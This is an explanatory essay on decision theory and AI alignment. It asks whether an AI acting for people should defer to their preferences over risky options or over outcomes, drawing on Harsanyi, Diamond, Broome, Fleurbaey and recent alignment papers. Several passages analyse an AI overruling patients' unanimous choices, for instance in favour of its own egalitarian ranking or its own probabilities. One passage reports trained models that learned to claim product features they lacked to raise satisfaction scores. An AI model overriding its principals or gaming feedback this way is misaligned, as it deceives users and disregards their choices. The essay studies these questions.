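# Ex ante and ex post deference: should an AI follow human preferences over risky options or over outcomes?

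## What does it mean for an AI to defer on options, or on outcomes?

An AI system that acts for people often has to choose before anyone knows how things will turn out. For example, it may have to recommend a treatment while doctors still disagree about the cause of the disease. The people it serves have preferences about outcomes and also about which risky option to take. An AI built to follow people's preferences therefore needs to know which of these preferences count.

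Welfare economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They call preferences *ex ante* when people hold them before the uncertainty resolves, and *ex post* when they concern what happens afterwards. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* reviews a decades-long debate over which of the two a "social observer", an imagined judge of what is good for a society, should respect. Much of that debate carries over if an AI takes the observer's place.

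### States, outcomes and options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic vocabulary with an example about an umbrella. A woman leaving the house can take her umbrella or leave it at home, and it may or may not rain. She may end up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet.

Rain and no rain are *states*. A state is one complete way the uncertain facts may turn out, and the chooser has no control over it. An *outcome* is what everyone ends up with once the state is known. Taking the umbrella and leaving it are *options*, which are things the chooser can do. Each option yields an outcome in every state. Decision theorists also call an option a *prospect*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats the two words as equivalent. To *prefer* one thing to another is, roughly, to find it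 more desirable or more worth choosing.

A *utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The numbers come from the person's preferences between gambles. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, works through the standard construction in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The best outcome gets the value 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the person likes exactly as much as getting that outcome for certain. The outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble. So if carrying an umbrella has utility 0.7, the woman is indifferent between carrying it and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of being dry with free hands and a 30% chance of getting soaked.

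*Expected utility* is the average of an option's utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. For an option f that yields the outcome f(s) in state s, with k states in all:

EU(f) = p(s₁) · u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₖ) · u(f(sₖ))

If the woman puts the probability of rain at 0.4, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 and taking it has 0.7, so she takes it. If she puts it at 0.2, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella rises to 0.8, so she leaves it, even though her feelings about rain and umbrellas have not changed.

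In roulette, the game fixes the probabilities, but people betting on a horse race must each judge them for themselves. Economists call the first case "risk" and the second "uncertainty", and Mongin and Pivato stress how important the difference is. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person whose preferences between options satisfy seven axioms chooses as if she maximised expected utility, with one definite set of probabilities. Those probabilities are her own, and someone else may satisfy the same axioms with quite different ones.

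### The two requirements

f ≻ᵢ g means that person i prefers f to g, and f ≻ g means that the AI prefers f to g.

*Ex ante deference* concerns options. If everyone prefers one option to another, the AI prefers it too:

if f ≻ᵢ g for every person i, then f ≻ g.

*Ex post deference* concerns outcomes, and it has two parts. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the AI prefers it too:

if x ≻ᵢ y for every person i, then x ≻ y.

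The AI then ranks options by way of its ranking of outcomes, and in doing so it respects *statewise dominance*. If it judges one option's outcome better in every state, it prefers that option, and if it judges the two outcomes equally good in every state, it is indifferent (written ~):

if f(s) ≻ g(s) for every state s, then f ≻ g;
if f(s) ~ g(s) for every state s, then f ~ g.

Statewise dominance is a weaker requirement than economists' usual ex post criterion, which, as Mongin and Pivato describe it, requires the observer to maximise expected utility. Under statewise dominance, the AI may weigh good and bad states in some other way, so long as it never picks an option whose outcome it considers worse than another option's in every state. Decision theorists generally find this requirement compelling, and many theories that reject expected utility keep it.

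An AI that defers on all options also defers on outcomes, because an outcome can be treated as an option that yields the same result in every state. Any conflict between the two kinds of deference must therefore involve options whose outcomes vary with the state. It arises because statewise dominance requires the AI's choices among those options to fit its own ranking of outcomes. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the two need not conflict when people assign the same probabilities to states and everyone, including the AI, maximises expected utility.

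Both requirements apply only when people are unanimous. Although people rarely agree on everything, a failure to defer is easier to identify when they do agree. If one person wants f and another wants g, the AI will disappoint somebody whatever it does, so that alone doesn't show that it has failed to defer. But if both want f and the AI picks g, it has overruled everyone it acts for, and it is hard to see in what sense it defers to them at all.

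The same test appears in research on training language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on reward models, which are scoring functions that developers fit to people's comparisons of a model's responses. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the reward model should score that response higher. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they regard this requirement as a baseline because every standard voting rule meets it. They present a theorem about a simple kind of reward model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. For some populations, the fitted model ranks a pair of responses in the opposite order to every annotator. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit can get a unanimous pair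 wrong.

However, these requirements cover only unanimous preferences. When people disagree about outcomes, the AI needs a further rule to rank them. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. An AI that adds up utilities is indifferent between the two, but one that multiplies them prefers the first.

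### Ana, Ben and the experimental treatment

Suppose that an AI has to choose an intervention for two people, Ana and Ben, who have the same disease. The doctors do not know whether the disease works by a certain mechanism, E. An experimental intervention, R, fully helps Ana and does nothing for Ben if E is right, and does the reverse if E is wrong. A safe intervention, S, brings both of them partial relief either way. The utilities are:

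| | Disease works by E | Disease does not work by E |
|---|---|---|
| R (experimental) | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 1 |
| S (safe) | Ana 0.6, Ben 0.6 | Ana 0.6, Ben 0.6 |

A utility of 1 marks each person's best result, but Li's way of constructing utilities doesn't show that reaching it benefits Ana and Ben equally. Mongin and Pivato recount a long dispute on this point, which the economist Amartya Sen opened with his objections to Harsanyi. The example assumes that the scales match, so that an AI can weigh Ana's gain against Ben's.

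Under ex ante deference, the AI compares the rows. It needs to know whether Ana and Ben would each rather have R or S, all things considered. Their answers may depend on anything that affects such a choice, including hunches about the disease that the AI thinks are mistaken. If both answer R, the AI must prefer R.

Under ex post deference, the AI compares the outcomes of R and S column by column. If E is right, the outcomes are (1, 0), with Ana's utility first, and (0.6, 0.6). Ana prefers (1, 0) and Ben prefers (0.6, 0.6). If E is wrong, their preferences are reversed. Because they disagree in both columns, the AI has to rank the outcomes by its own rule. If that rule favours the same intervention in both columns, the AI chooses that intervention by statewise dominance. None of these steps uses Ana's or Ben's beliefs about the mechanism, so the AI may pick S even when those beliefs lead both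 of them to prefer R.

A person's choice between R and S can reflect three different things, and an AI that sees only the choice cannot tell them apart.

People may have different utilities, meaning they value the same outcome differently. Ana might value partial relief at 0.6, while another patient, who cannot bear the remaining symptoms, values it at 0.3.

Ana might think E is likely while Ben thinks it is unlikely, perhaps because they have read different studies. An AI may reasonably defer to them less in this case, since their beliefs about a disease can be factually wrong, unlike their wish for relief. Mongin and Pivato report the classic objection that ex ante unanimity gives people authority over facts as well as values.

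They may also take risk differently. A person's *attitude to risk* is how far they accept a spread of possible results for a better average. This is hard to separate from their utilities, because expected utility theory already represents it in the utility function. Someone who would rather have $500 for certain than toss a coin for $1,000 or nothing has a utility function that flattens out as the sums grow, which Li, following the usual reading, interprets as aversion to risk. Ana's caution may therefore already be part of her 0.6. Two patients who have the same utilities and probabilities, and who both maximise expected utility, cannot disagree about R and S.

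Some people do not maximise expected utility, though, and it is far from obvious that they must. The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, adds a function for how much weight a person gives to better results of a given probability. Two people who follow this rule can agree on every utility and probability and still choose differently, because one gives less weight to the chance of doing well. Attitude to risk is separate from wants and beliefs only in a theory of this sort.

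### Deference in writing on AI

Li's paper includes a formal "deference principle" as one condition in a definition of when an AI's preferences are aligned with human ones. The principle concerns *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. It says that the AI should prefer lottery p to lottery q if humans prefer p to every lottery they consider worse than q. When human preferences are consistent, preferring p to q is enough to meet this condition, because humans will then also prefer p to anything they consider worse than q. But Li allows for human preferences that violate the axioms of rational choice, and for those the principle limits deference to cases where p does at least as well as q against every alternative.

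The Lean code in the paper reverses the implication in the prose, so the prose is the version to use. (A proof checker does not test whether a definition matches what its author intended.) The code also requires only that the AI rank p at least as high as q. An AI that was indifferent between all lotteries would meet that condition, which is a good reason to state ex ante deference with strict preference.

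Since lotteries are options, Li's principle is a form of ex ante deference. But the problem between Ana and Ben cannot arise in Li's setup. Li uses a single relation for "human preferences", as if there were only one human or many people's preferences had already been combined. The probabilities are also part of each lottery, so people cannot disagree about them.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a widespread view in the field that they call preference matching. On this view, an AI aligned with one *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts, should do whatever best satisfies that person's preferences, and an AI with several principals should satisfy their aggregate preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this view. They would rather align each AI system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected.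 Preference matching is also ambiguous. Satisfying Ana's preferences could mean picking the intervention she would pick, or picking the one with the highest expected utility, calculated from her utilities for the outcomes and the AI's own probabilities.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes the state of research on aggregating preferences in mid-2026. In the methods it covers, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The survey discusses lotteries as a way to randomise between responses when majority preferences form a cycle. The chance is then in the AI's choice of response, with known probabilities, and not in uncertainty about the world, such as whether a disease works by mechanism E. The survey does not consider annotators who differ in their beliefs about the world or in their attitudes to risk.

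Yet a response that recommends R is itself an uncertain option. When an annotator prefers it to a response that recommends S, her single choice reflects her wants, her beliefs and her attitude to risk. Training on such choices comes close to ex ante deference, whether or not the developers intended this.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to separate the judgement about options from the judgement about outcomes by distinguishing a user's "foresight value" from a "hindsight value". Both are expected utilities based on the user's preferences over results. Foresight value uses the user's beliefs after talking to the AI, while hindsight value uses the beliefs in the AI's model of the world.

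In one study, researchers trained small language models to advise simulated customers, including shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature. A purchase without the feature scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price at which the shopper could have met the need, divided by the price paid. When a simulated judge rated the advice right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real score fell below zero, because the models learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the judge first saw a simulated result of the purchase, satisfaction and the real score rose together. Most of this evidence comes from language models playing the customers, although a study with human users supported the same conclusion. The results count against deferring to preferences over options when the AI itself can distort the beliefs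 behind them, which is a narrower case than honest disagreement about a disease.

An AI that learns from hindsight feedback also relies on its own beliefs, which may differ from the user's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines this problem in assistance games, which are models of an AI that acts for a human and must work out what the human wants. If the AI learns only the human's tastes and forms its beliefs independently, the two may decide differently even when their tastes match. For example, an AI could know Ana's values of 1, 0 and 0.6 exactly but think E less likely than she does, and so choose S for her when she would have chosen R.

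## When do the two kinds of deference agree?

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that shows when an AI can satisfy both requirements. The theorem was about the welfare of a society, but the mathematics is the same for anyone who chooses on behalf of a group. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists an AI acting for a collection of humans as one case the theorem may cover.

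### Harsanyi's theorem

Applied to an AI, the theorem has four assumptions:

- Everyone, including the AI, assigns the same probabilities to the states.
- Each person prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility for them.
- The AI maximises expected utility too, with a utility function of its own.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the AI.

It follows that the AI's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. With n people:

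U(f) = w₁ · EU₁(f) + … + wₙ · EUₙ(f) + c

The assumptions don't guarantee that the weights are positive. Hänni points out that an AI that gives everyone a weight of −1 also passes the indifference test, even though it prefers whatever people like less. To rule this out, Mongin and Pivato also require the AI to prefer an option if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The weights can then all be positive.

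*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the result with two people sharing out fruit. The same proof works for Ana and Ben.

Let (1, 1) be the outcome in which both recover fully and (0, 0) the one in which neither gets any better. We can scale the AI's utility so that (0, 0) has utility 0 and (1, 1) has utility 1. Let α be its utility for (1, 0), in which only Ana recovers, and β its utility for (0, 1). We want to find its utility for (0.6, 0.6), the outcome of the safe intervention.

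1. Compare two coin tosses. The first gives (0.6, 0.6) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (0.6, 0) on heads and (0, 0.6) on tails. In both, Ana has a 50% chance of 0.6 and a 50% chance of 0, and so does Ben. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the AI must be as well.
2. Ana is indifferent between partial relief for certain and a 60% chance of full recovery, because that is what a utility of 0.6 means. If Ben gets 0 either way, he is indifferent too. The AI must therefore value (0.6, 0) as much as a 60% chance of (1, 0) with (0, 0) otherwise, which is worth 0.6α.
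3. By the same reasoning, (0, 0.6) is worth 0.6β.
4. The first toss is worth half the AI's utility for (0.6, 0.6). The second is worth half of 0.6α + 0.6β. Since the AI is indifferent between the tosses, its utility for (0.6, 0.6) is 0.6α + 0.6β.

These steps work for any pair of utilities, so α and β are the weights on Ana and Ben. Applying the steps to (1, 1) also shows that α + β = 1.

The proof relies on outcomes such as (1, 1), which neither intervention can produce. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof also assumed that people's outcomes can be freely recombined, and that he made this explicit only in 1992. They don't consider the assumption a problem, because ethical theory can consider cases that are only logically possible.

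Hänni's proof uses linear algebra to avoid the assumption. It treats each person's utilities for the possible outcomes as a vector, and does the same for the AI. If the AI's vector were not a weighted sum of the people's vectors plus a constant, part of it would be at right angles to all of them. A small shift of probability in that direction would change the AI's expected utility but leave every person indifferent, which contradicts the fourth assumption.

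### Adding over people and averaging over states

The theorem makes the two kinds of deference compatible because, with one shared probability p, it makes no difference whether the AI first averages over states or first adds over people. For two people and an option f:

α · [p(E) · u₁(f(E)) + p(not E) · u₁(f(not E))] + β · [p(E) · u₂(f(E)) + p(not E) · u₂(f(not E))]

= p(E) · [α · u₁(f(E)) + β · u₂(f(E))] + p(not E) · [α · u₁(f(not E)) + β · u₂(f(not E))]

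The first line is a weighted sum of expected utilities. If everyone prefers f to g, each person's expected utility is higher for f, so with positive weights the sum is higher too, and the AI defers ex ante. The second line is the expected value of a weighted sum. The AI ranks the outcomes in each state and then averages over the states, so it defers ex post, respecting unanimous preferences over outcomes and statewise dominance. The step from one line to the other takes p outside the brackets, which is impossible if Ana and Ben have different probabilities.

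Ana's expected utility from R is the probability of E, so she prefers R to S if that probability is above 0.6. Ben's is the probability that E is wrong, so he prefers R to S if the probability of E is below 0.4.

| Shared probability of E | Ana prefers | Ben prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | S | R |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | S | S |
| Above 0.6 | R | S |

If Ana and Ben agree on the probability, they can't both prefer R, because their expected utilities from R add up to 1 and would need to add up to more than 1.2. An AI that gives them equal weight always prefers S, so in this case it never overrules them both.

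With unequal weights, the AI may choose R. Suppose that Ana's weight is 0.8, Ben's is 0.2, and the shared probability of E is 0.7. If the AI averages over states for each person and then adds over people, R is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If it adds over people in each state and then averages over states, R is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, which is also 0.62. S is worth 0.6, so the AI picks R. Ben would object but Ana would not, so the AI still satisfies both requirements. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Ana's and Ben's can be compared only because the example assumes that their scales match.

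### Mennen's argument about "Friendly AI"

Alex Mennen applied the theorem to AI in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such a "Friendly AI" has to combine everyone's preferences somehow. Mennen argues that adding up utilities is better than the alternatives, although many people dislike it because of "utility monsters", imagined beings who gain so much from resources that the sum favours giving them everything.

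He starts from three axioms. The first is that every person and the AI maximise expected utility. The second is that if every person prefers one choice to another, so does the AI. The third is that there is at least one pair of choices, C and D, where everyone prefers C to D.

The unanimity axiom is ex ante deference, since Mennen's "choices" include gambles. It covers only strict preferences, whereas Harsanyi made an assumption about indifference, but Mennen shows how to derive the indifference condition from the strict one. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B and prefers C to D, but the AI prefers B to A. The AI must choose between two gambles. The first almost always yields A, with a tiny chance of C. The second almost always yields B, with the same tiny chance of D. Everyone prefers the first gamble because of the chance of C rather than D. But if that chance is small enough,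 the AI's preference for B outweighs it, and the AI violates the axiom by picking the second gamble.

So unless an AI maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, there are choices on which it will go against everyone or fail to maximise expected utility. This is a strong argument against adding a fixed preference of the developers' own, however well meant, but it does much less to protect individuals. In the comments, Mennen accepted that an AI could satisfy the axioms by adopting one person's utility function and giving everyone else a weight of 0. An AI that served only Ana would satisfy ex ante deference, because no preference is unanimous unless she shares it. Mongin and Pivato's stronger condition excludes this AI, which would be indifferent to whether Ben is helped when Ana is unaffected.

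Mennen also uses the theorem to argue against giving the AI a separate concern for equality. In his view, equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and their utilities already reflect that. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's discussion helps explain this. Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have a total of about 3.2. The AI prefers the equal outcome even though total well-being is the same, but only because people are averse to gambling with their own well-being. Someone could be happy to gamble and still think it unfair for one person to have everything, and the theorem doesn't show that they are confused.

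### Which assumptions can fail

One of the first commenters on the post noted that people who reject a premise of a theorem don't have to accept its conclusion. Others then objected to particular premises, and three of their objections anticipate the conflicts between ex ante and ex post deference.

One commenter said that humans don't maximise expected utility. Mennen replied that he saw no way to aggregate people's preferences except by modelling them as expected utility maximisers who make mistakes in their actual decisions. This model is reasonable for someone who misreads the odds, but less convincing for someone who understands them and gives extra weight to bad results, as Buchak's theory allows. Conflicts over attitudes to risk arise when the people an AI serves don't all maximise expected utility.

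Another commenter asked about research that drops the assumption of shared probabilities, where the results are mostly negative. Mennen didn't think this mattered much for a Friendly AI, which could estimate probabilities better than anyone else. Unanimity could then apply to what everyone would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. This restores agreement between the two kinds of deference, but only by replacing people's beliefs with the AI's. If Ana and Ben both ask for R because each expects to be the one it helps, the AI would work out what they would want given its own probability of E. As the table shows, they would never both want R, so the AI could refuse them both and still count as deferring to them in Mennen's sense. It would not satisfy ex ante deference, which concerns the preferences people actually have.

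The commenters also questioned whether the AI itself should maximise expected utility. One imagined six people who all want the same slice of pie, where the fair thing to do is to roll a die. The expected utility of the roll is an average of the utilities of its six results, so it can't be higher than all of them. If those results are equally good, an AI that strictly prefers the roll is therefore not maximising expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond had raised essentially the same objection against Harsanyi. The commenter thought that most methods of combining preferences break the assumption that the AI maximises expected utility, rather than unanimity, and didn't find that especially terrible.

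Mennen replied with a stronger version of unanimity, which considers all the choices the AI might face together. In Mennen's example, there are two people and three outcomes, with utilities of (0, 4) for A, (1, 1) for B and (4, 0) for C. The AI is equally likely to have to choose between A and B or between B and C. If it favors whoever is worse off, it picks B each time and both people get 1. If it adds up utilities, it picks A or C and each person gets 2 on average, so both would prefer the AI that adds. But Mennen judges the AI before anyone knows which choice will come up. Afterwards, one person always has 4 and the other has 0, which is the inequality an egalitarian objects to.

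Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber show in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* that an AI that respects statewise dominance without maximising expected utility has less freedom to escape Harsanyi's conclusion than one might expect. They keep shared probabilities but don't assume expected utility for society or for individuals. Their main assumptions are statewise dominance for society and *stochastic dominance* for individuals. An option stochastically dominates another for Ana if, for every level of utility, it gives her no greater chance of ending up at or below that level, and for some level a smaller chance. If one option stochastically dominates another for somebody and everyone else's chances are at least as good, society must prefer it. If each person's chances are the same under both options, society must be indifferent.

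Together with some more technical conditions, these assumptions imply that society maximises the expected value of a sum, in which each person's utility may first go through an increasing function. The theorem for a fixed population needs at least three people, but two are enough to illustrate the main step of the proof. Suppose that E has a probability of one half and that the AI has already been shown to add up utilities within each state. The safe intervention S can then go through a series of changes, each of which leaves the AI indifferent:

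| Change | Disease works by E | Disease does not work by E |
|---|---|---|
| Start with S | Ana 0.6, Ben 0.6 | Ana 0.6, Ben 0.6 |
| Give each state's total to one person | Ana 1.2, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 1.2 |
| Move Ben's 1.2 to the other state | Ana 1.2, Ben 1.2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| Give the total to Ana | Ana 2.4, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

The same changes turn R into an option that gives Ana 2 if the disease works by E and nothing otherwise. That is worse than getting 2.4 in the same state, so the AI must prefer S to R. It therefore ranks the two options by their expected totals without having been told to maximise expected utility.

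Moving Ben's 1.2 to the other state is the controversial part. It leaves his chances unchanged, but Ana and Ben now always end up equal, whereas before they never did. Harsanyi's theorem also requires indifference to this kind of change, in its comparison of the two coin tosses. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that several economists would prefer the option with equal outcomes. In a second theorem, which lets the population vary, they replace the condition on individuals with a weaker one that doesn't require this indifference by itself. The weaker condition still implies the indifference when combined with their other assumptions.

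## What does Diamond's coin-flip case show?

The best-known objection to Harsanyi's theorem concerns a good that nobody can divide. Suppose that Ana and Ben each need a kidney and only one is available, as in the version that Segal presents in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*. Getting the kidney has utility 1 for either of them, and going without has utility 0. The AI can give it to Ana, give it to Ben, or toss a fair coin. With Ana's utility first, the outcomes are:

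| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ana | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Give it to Ben | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Toss a coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Diamond (1967) thought flipping a coin was better than giving the gift directly to one person, because the flip gives both people a chance. He made this point in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper.

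An AI that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the coin toss if it considers (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, for the same reason that it could not prefer to roll a die for the slice of pie. If it adds up utilities with equal weights, for example, each gift has a utility of 1 and the toss has an expected utility of 1. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that statewise dominance is enough to rule out a preference for the toss, even if the AI does not maximise expected utility. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the AI is indifferent between the outcomes of the three options, so it must be indifferent between the options.

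Fleurbaey (2009) observes in *Assessing risky social situations* that the toss always leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing, just as a gift does. A rule that favors equality in final outcomes therefore also ranks the two equally. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* makes a similar criticism of five leading economic theories of fairness, all of which depend only on how people end up. When these theories are extended to lotteries using expected utility, none of them reflects a concern for fair chances.

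However, the two kinds of deference do not yet conflict in Diamond's case. Ana and Ben agree on the probabilities, but Ana would most like to get the kidney for certain, then the toss, then the gift to Ben, and Ben's order is the reverse. They don't agree on any pair of options, so ex ante deference requires nothing, and an AI that is indifferent between the options satisfies both kinds of deference. The case instead challenges the AI's own reasoning. If the toss is better, then either statewise dominance is wrong or the table leaves out something that matters about the outcomes.

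### When the AI cares about equal outcomes

A real conflict arises if the AI can also give both patients a treatment worth 0.45 to each.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the kidney | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Treat both | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) |

The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for each person, so both prefer it, and under ex ante deference the AI must prefer it too. But suppose the AI ranks outcomes by adding the square roots of people's utilities, which penalizes inequality. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 1, while (0.45, 0.45) scores 2 × √0.45, or about 1.34. Whichever way the coin lands, the AI ranks the outcome of treating both patients higher. By statewise dominance, it must treat both, even though each patient prefers the toss.

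With square roots, the same conflict arises for any treatment worth between 0.25 and 0.5 to each patient. Above 0.5, Ana and Ben also prefer the treatment. At 0.25, the AI ranks the equal outcome as equally good as (1, 0), so 0.25 is the "equally distributed equivalent" of (1, 0). Other ways of favouring equality would move the lower limit. To avoid the conflict entirely, the AI would have to rank (1, 0) at least as high as any equal outcome below (0.5, 0.5), and it would then have no concern for equality in this case.

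Everyone agrees on the probabilities, and both patients maximise expected utility, so the conflict comes entirely from the AI's concern for equality. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, the square root represented people's own aversion to gambling with their well-being, but here it represents an aversion to inequality that the AI adds and neither patient asked for. Ana's and Ben's utilities already include any caution they feel about gambles, and they still want the toss.

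An AI could also apply the square roots at a later stage, to each person's expected utility instead of to the utilities in each state. Fleurbaey calls this "ex-ante egalitarianism" and the first approach "ex-post egalitarianism". The scores are:

| Rule | Give it to Ana | Toss | Treat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add utilities, then average over states | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ex-post egalitarian: add square roots in each state, then average over states | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
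| Ex-ante egalitarian: average over states for each person, then add square roots | 1 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

The ex-ante egalitarian AI agrees with Diamond about the coin and with Ana and Ben about the treatment. But it picks the toss even though it ranks both possible results below (0.45, 0.45).

Fleurbaey gives a larger-scale example of this problem, in which climate change will either benefit the far north and south at the expense of the tropics or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being will be much worse than it would be without climate change. If each person's possible gains balance their possible losses, nobody's expected utility falls, so an ex-ante egalitarian considers the change harmless despite knowing that the result will be a catastrophe. More generally, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) write in *Fair management of social risk* that a policy that is sure to make things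 worse by increasing inequality can look attractive beforehand if everyone has a reasonable chance of benefiting.

Fleurbaey's defence of statewise dominance uses an imaginary adviser who knows the true state and ranks outcomes exactly as the chooser does. An AI that could get this adviser's recommendation should follow it. In the kidney case, the adviser would recommend treating both patients whichever way the coin lands, so the AI can work out the advice without hearing it. I see no easy answer to this argument if the AI really does rank outcomes by square roots, though one can still ask whether an AI that defers to Ana and Ben should rank them that way.

 

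Another argument for overruling the patients' agreement rests on what the AI knows. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, note that the observer is sure of the final distribution in such cases, while the individuals don't know their own place in it. Somebody is bound to lose, and that person agrees to the gamble only because they don't yet know they will lose. Overruling the agreement would benefit the future loser, but it would harm the future winner more (0.55 against 0.45), and neither patient is mistaken about the odds.

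The ex-post egalitarian rule also goes further than a concern for equality can justify. Suppose that a coin toss would give both patients 1 on heads and both 0 on tails, and that both prefer this to the treatment, which gives each a certain 0.45. The rule scores the two results of the toss as 2 and 0, an average of 1, and the treatment as 1.34. The AI therefore again overrides their preference and chooses the treatment, even though the patients would be equally well off whichever way the coin landed. Statewise dominance doesn't require this, because the toss has the better outcome on heads. Fleurbaey considers such paternalism hard to justify, and uses the equally distributed equivalent to build a different criterion that avoids it.

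### Broome's reply: fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome offered a way to accept Diamond's judgement while keeping expected utility. As Fleurbaey explains it, if the toss is better than the gift, then Ana having the kidney after a fair toss must be better than Ana having it without one. The two outcomes look the same only because the utilities leave out how people were treated.

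Suppose that going without the kidney is worse by 0.1 for someone who never had a chance of getting it. Giving it to Ana then yields utilities of (1, −0.1) for Ana and Ben, and giving it to Ben yields (−0.1, 1). The toss still yields (1, 0) or (0, 1). An AI that adds up utilities now scores the toss at 1 and giving the kidney directly to either person at 0.9, however the coin lands, so it can prefer the toss without violating statewise dominance.

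The drawback is that statewise dominance then rules out much less. To know how good Ben's outcome is when the coin lands heads, the AI must know what he would have got on tails. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept this and let the value of an outcome depend on what could have happened instead. They find that a milder form of the dilemma remains. The full dilemma returns if the AI must also be able to evaluate a choice that affects only some people without knowing how well off everyone else is, including people who died long ago.

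For an AI that defers to people, it also matters whose view of fairness goes into the utilities. The AI should count the 0.1 if Ben minds being passed over without a chance, because it is then part of his own preferences. If he doesn't mind, the AI has changed his utility to fit its own idea of fairness. Broome treats a person's utility as their contribution to the good of society, and Fleurbaey and colleagues raise the related worry that this approach doesn't make clear how far such utilities may depart from what people prefer.

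The reply has the same problem in the second case. If Ana and Ben each lost 0.06 from any unequal outcome, the toss would be worth only 0.44 to each, so they would both choose the treatment and the conflict would disappear. But by assumption, they have already considered everything they care about and still prefer the toss. Subtracting 0.06 anyway would only hide that the AI is overruling them.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain Diamond's preference by the value of chances themselves. They say a 50% chance of the kidney can be worth more than half as much as the kidney. If the kidney is worth 1 and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.6, the toss is worth 1.2 because both patients get that chance, while giving the kidney to one of them outright is worth 1. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to count this value as part of the outcomes or to give up statewise dominance. By "chance" they mean an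 objective probability, not a degree of belief. This matters for the experimental intervention R because the disease either already works by E or doesn't, so an AI that is 50% confident in E does not obviously give Ana and Ben equal chances by choosing R.

### Machina's parent and the second toss

If tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to Ana, tossing again might also seem better after the coin lands heads. The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discusses a parent who would rather toss a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat than pick one of the children. The child who loses can cite that preference and ask for another toss. An ex-ante egalitarian AI that restarted its calculation after each toss would again score tossing at 1.41 and giving the kidney to the winner at 1, so it would keep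 tossing and never give anyone the kidney.

Machina answers that a risk someone has borne still counts after it is over, and the losing child has had a chance. Fleurbaey reports a similar proposal by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, in which the decision-maker calculates expected utilities only before the toss and then keeps to the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson add that a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If the AI tosses again whenever Ana wins, she gets the kidney only if she wins twice, so her overall chance is ¼ and Ben's is ¾. A parent who cares about equal chances therefore has a reason to stop after one toss.

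The more general objection is that people with Diamond's preference are *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that they make plans they later don't want to carry out. Bradley and Stefánsson test this with a three-person case. Suppose Cara needs the kidney too. The AI can give it to Ana, for whom it is worth 1, or toss a coin between Ben and Cara, which slightly lowers its value to the winner, to 0.98.

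Before the toss, Ben and Cara each have an expected utility of 0.49, so the ex-ante egalitarian AI scores the toss at 2 × √0.49 = 1.4 and giving Ana the kidney at 1. Once Ben has won, the choice is between a utility of 0.98 for him and 1 for Ana, and the AI prefers to give the kidney to Ana. If it foresees this, it won't toss the coin.

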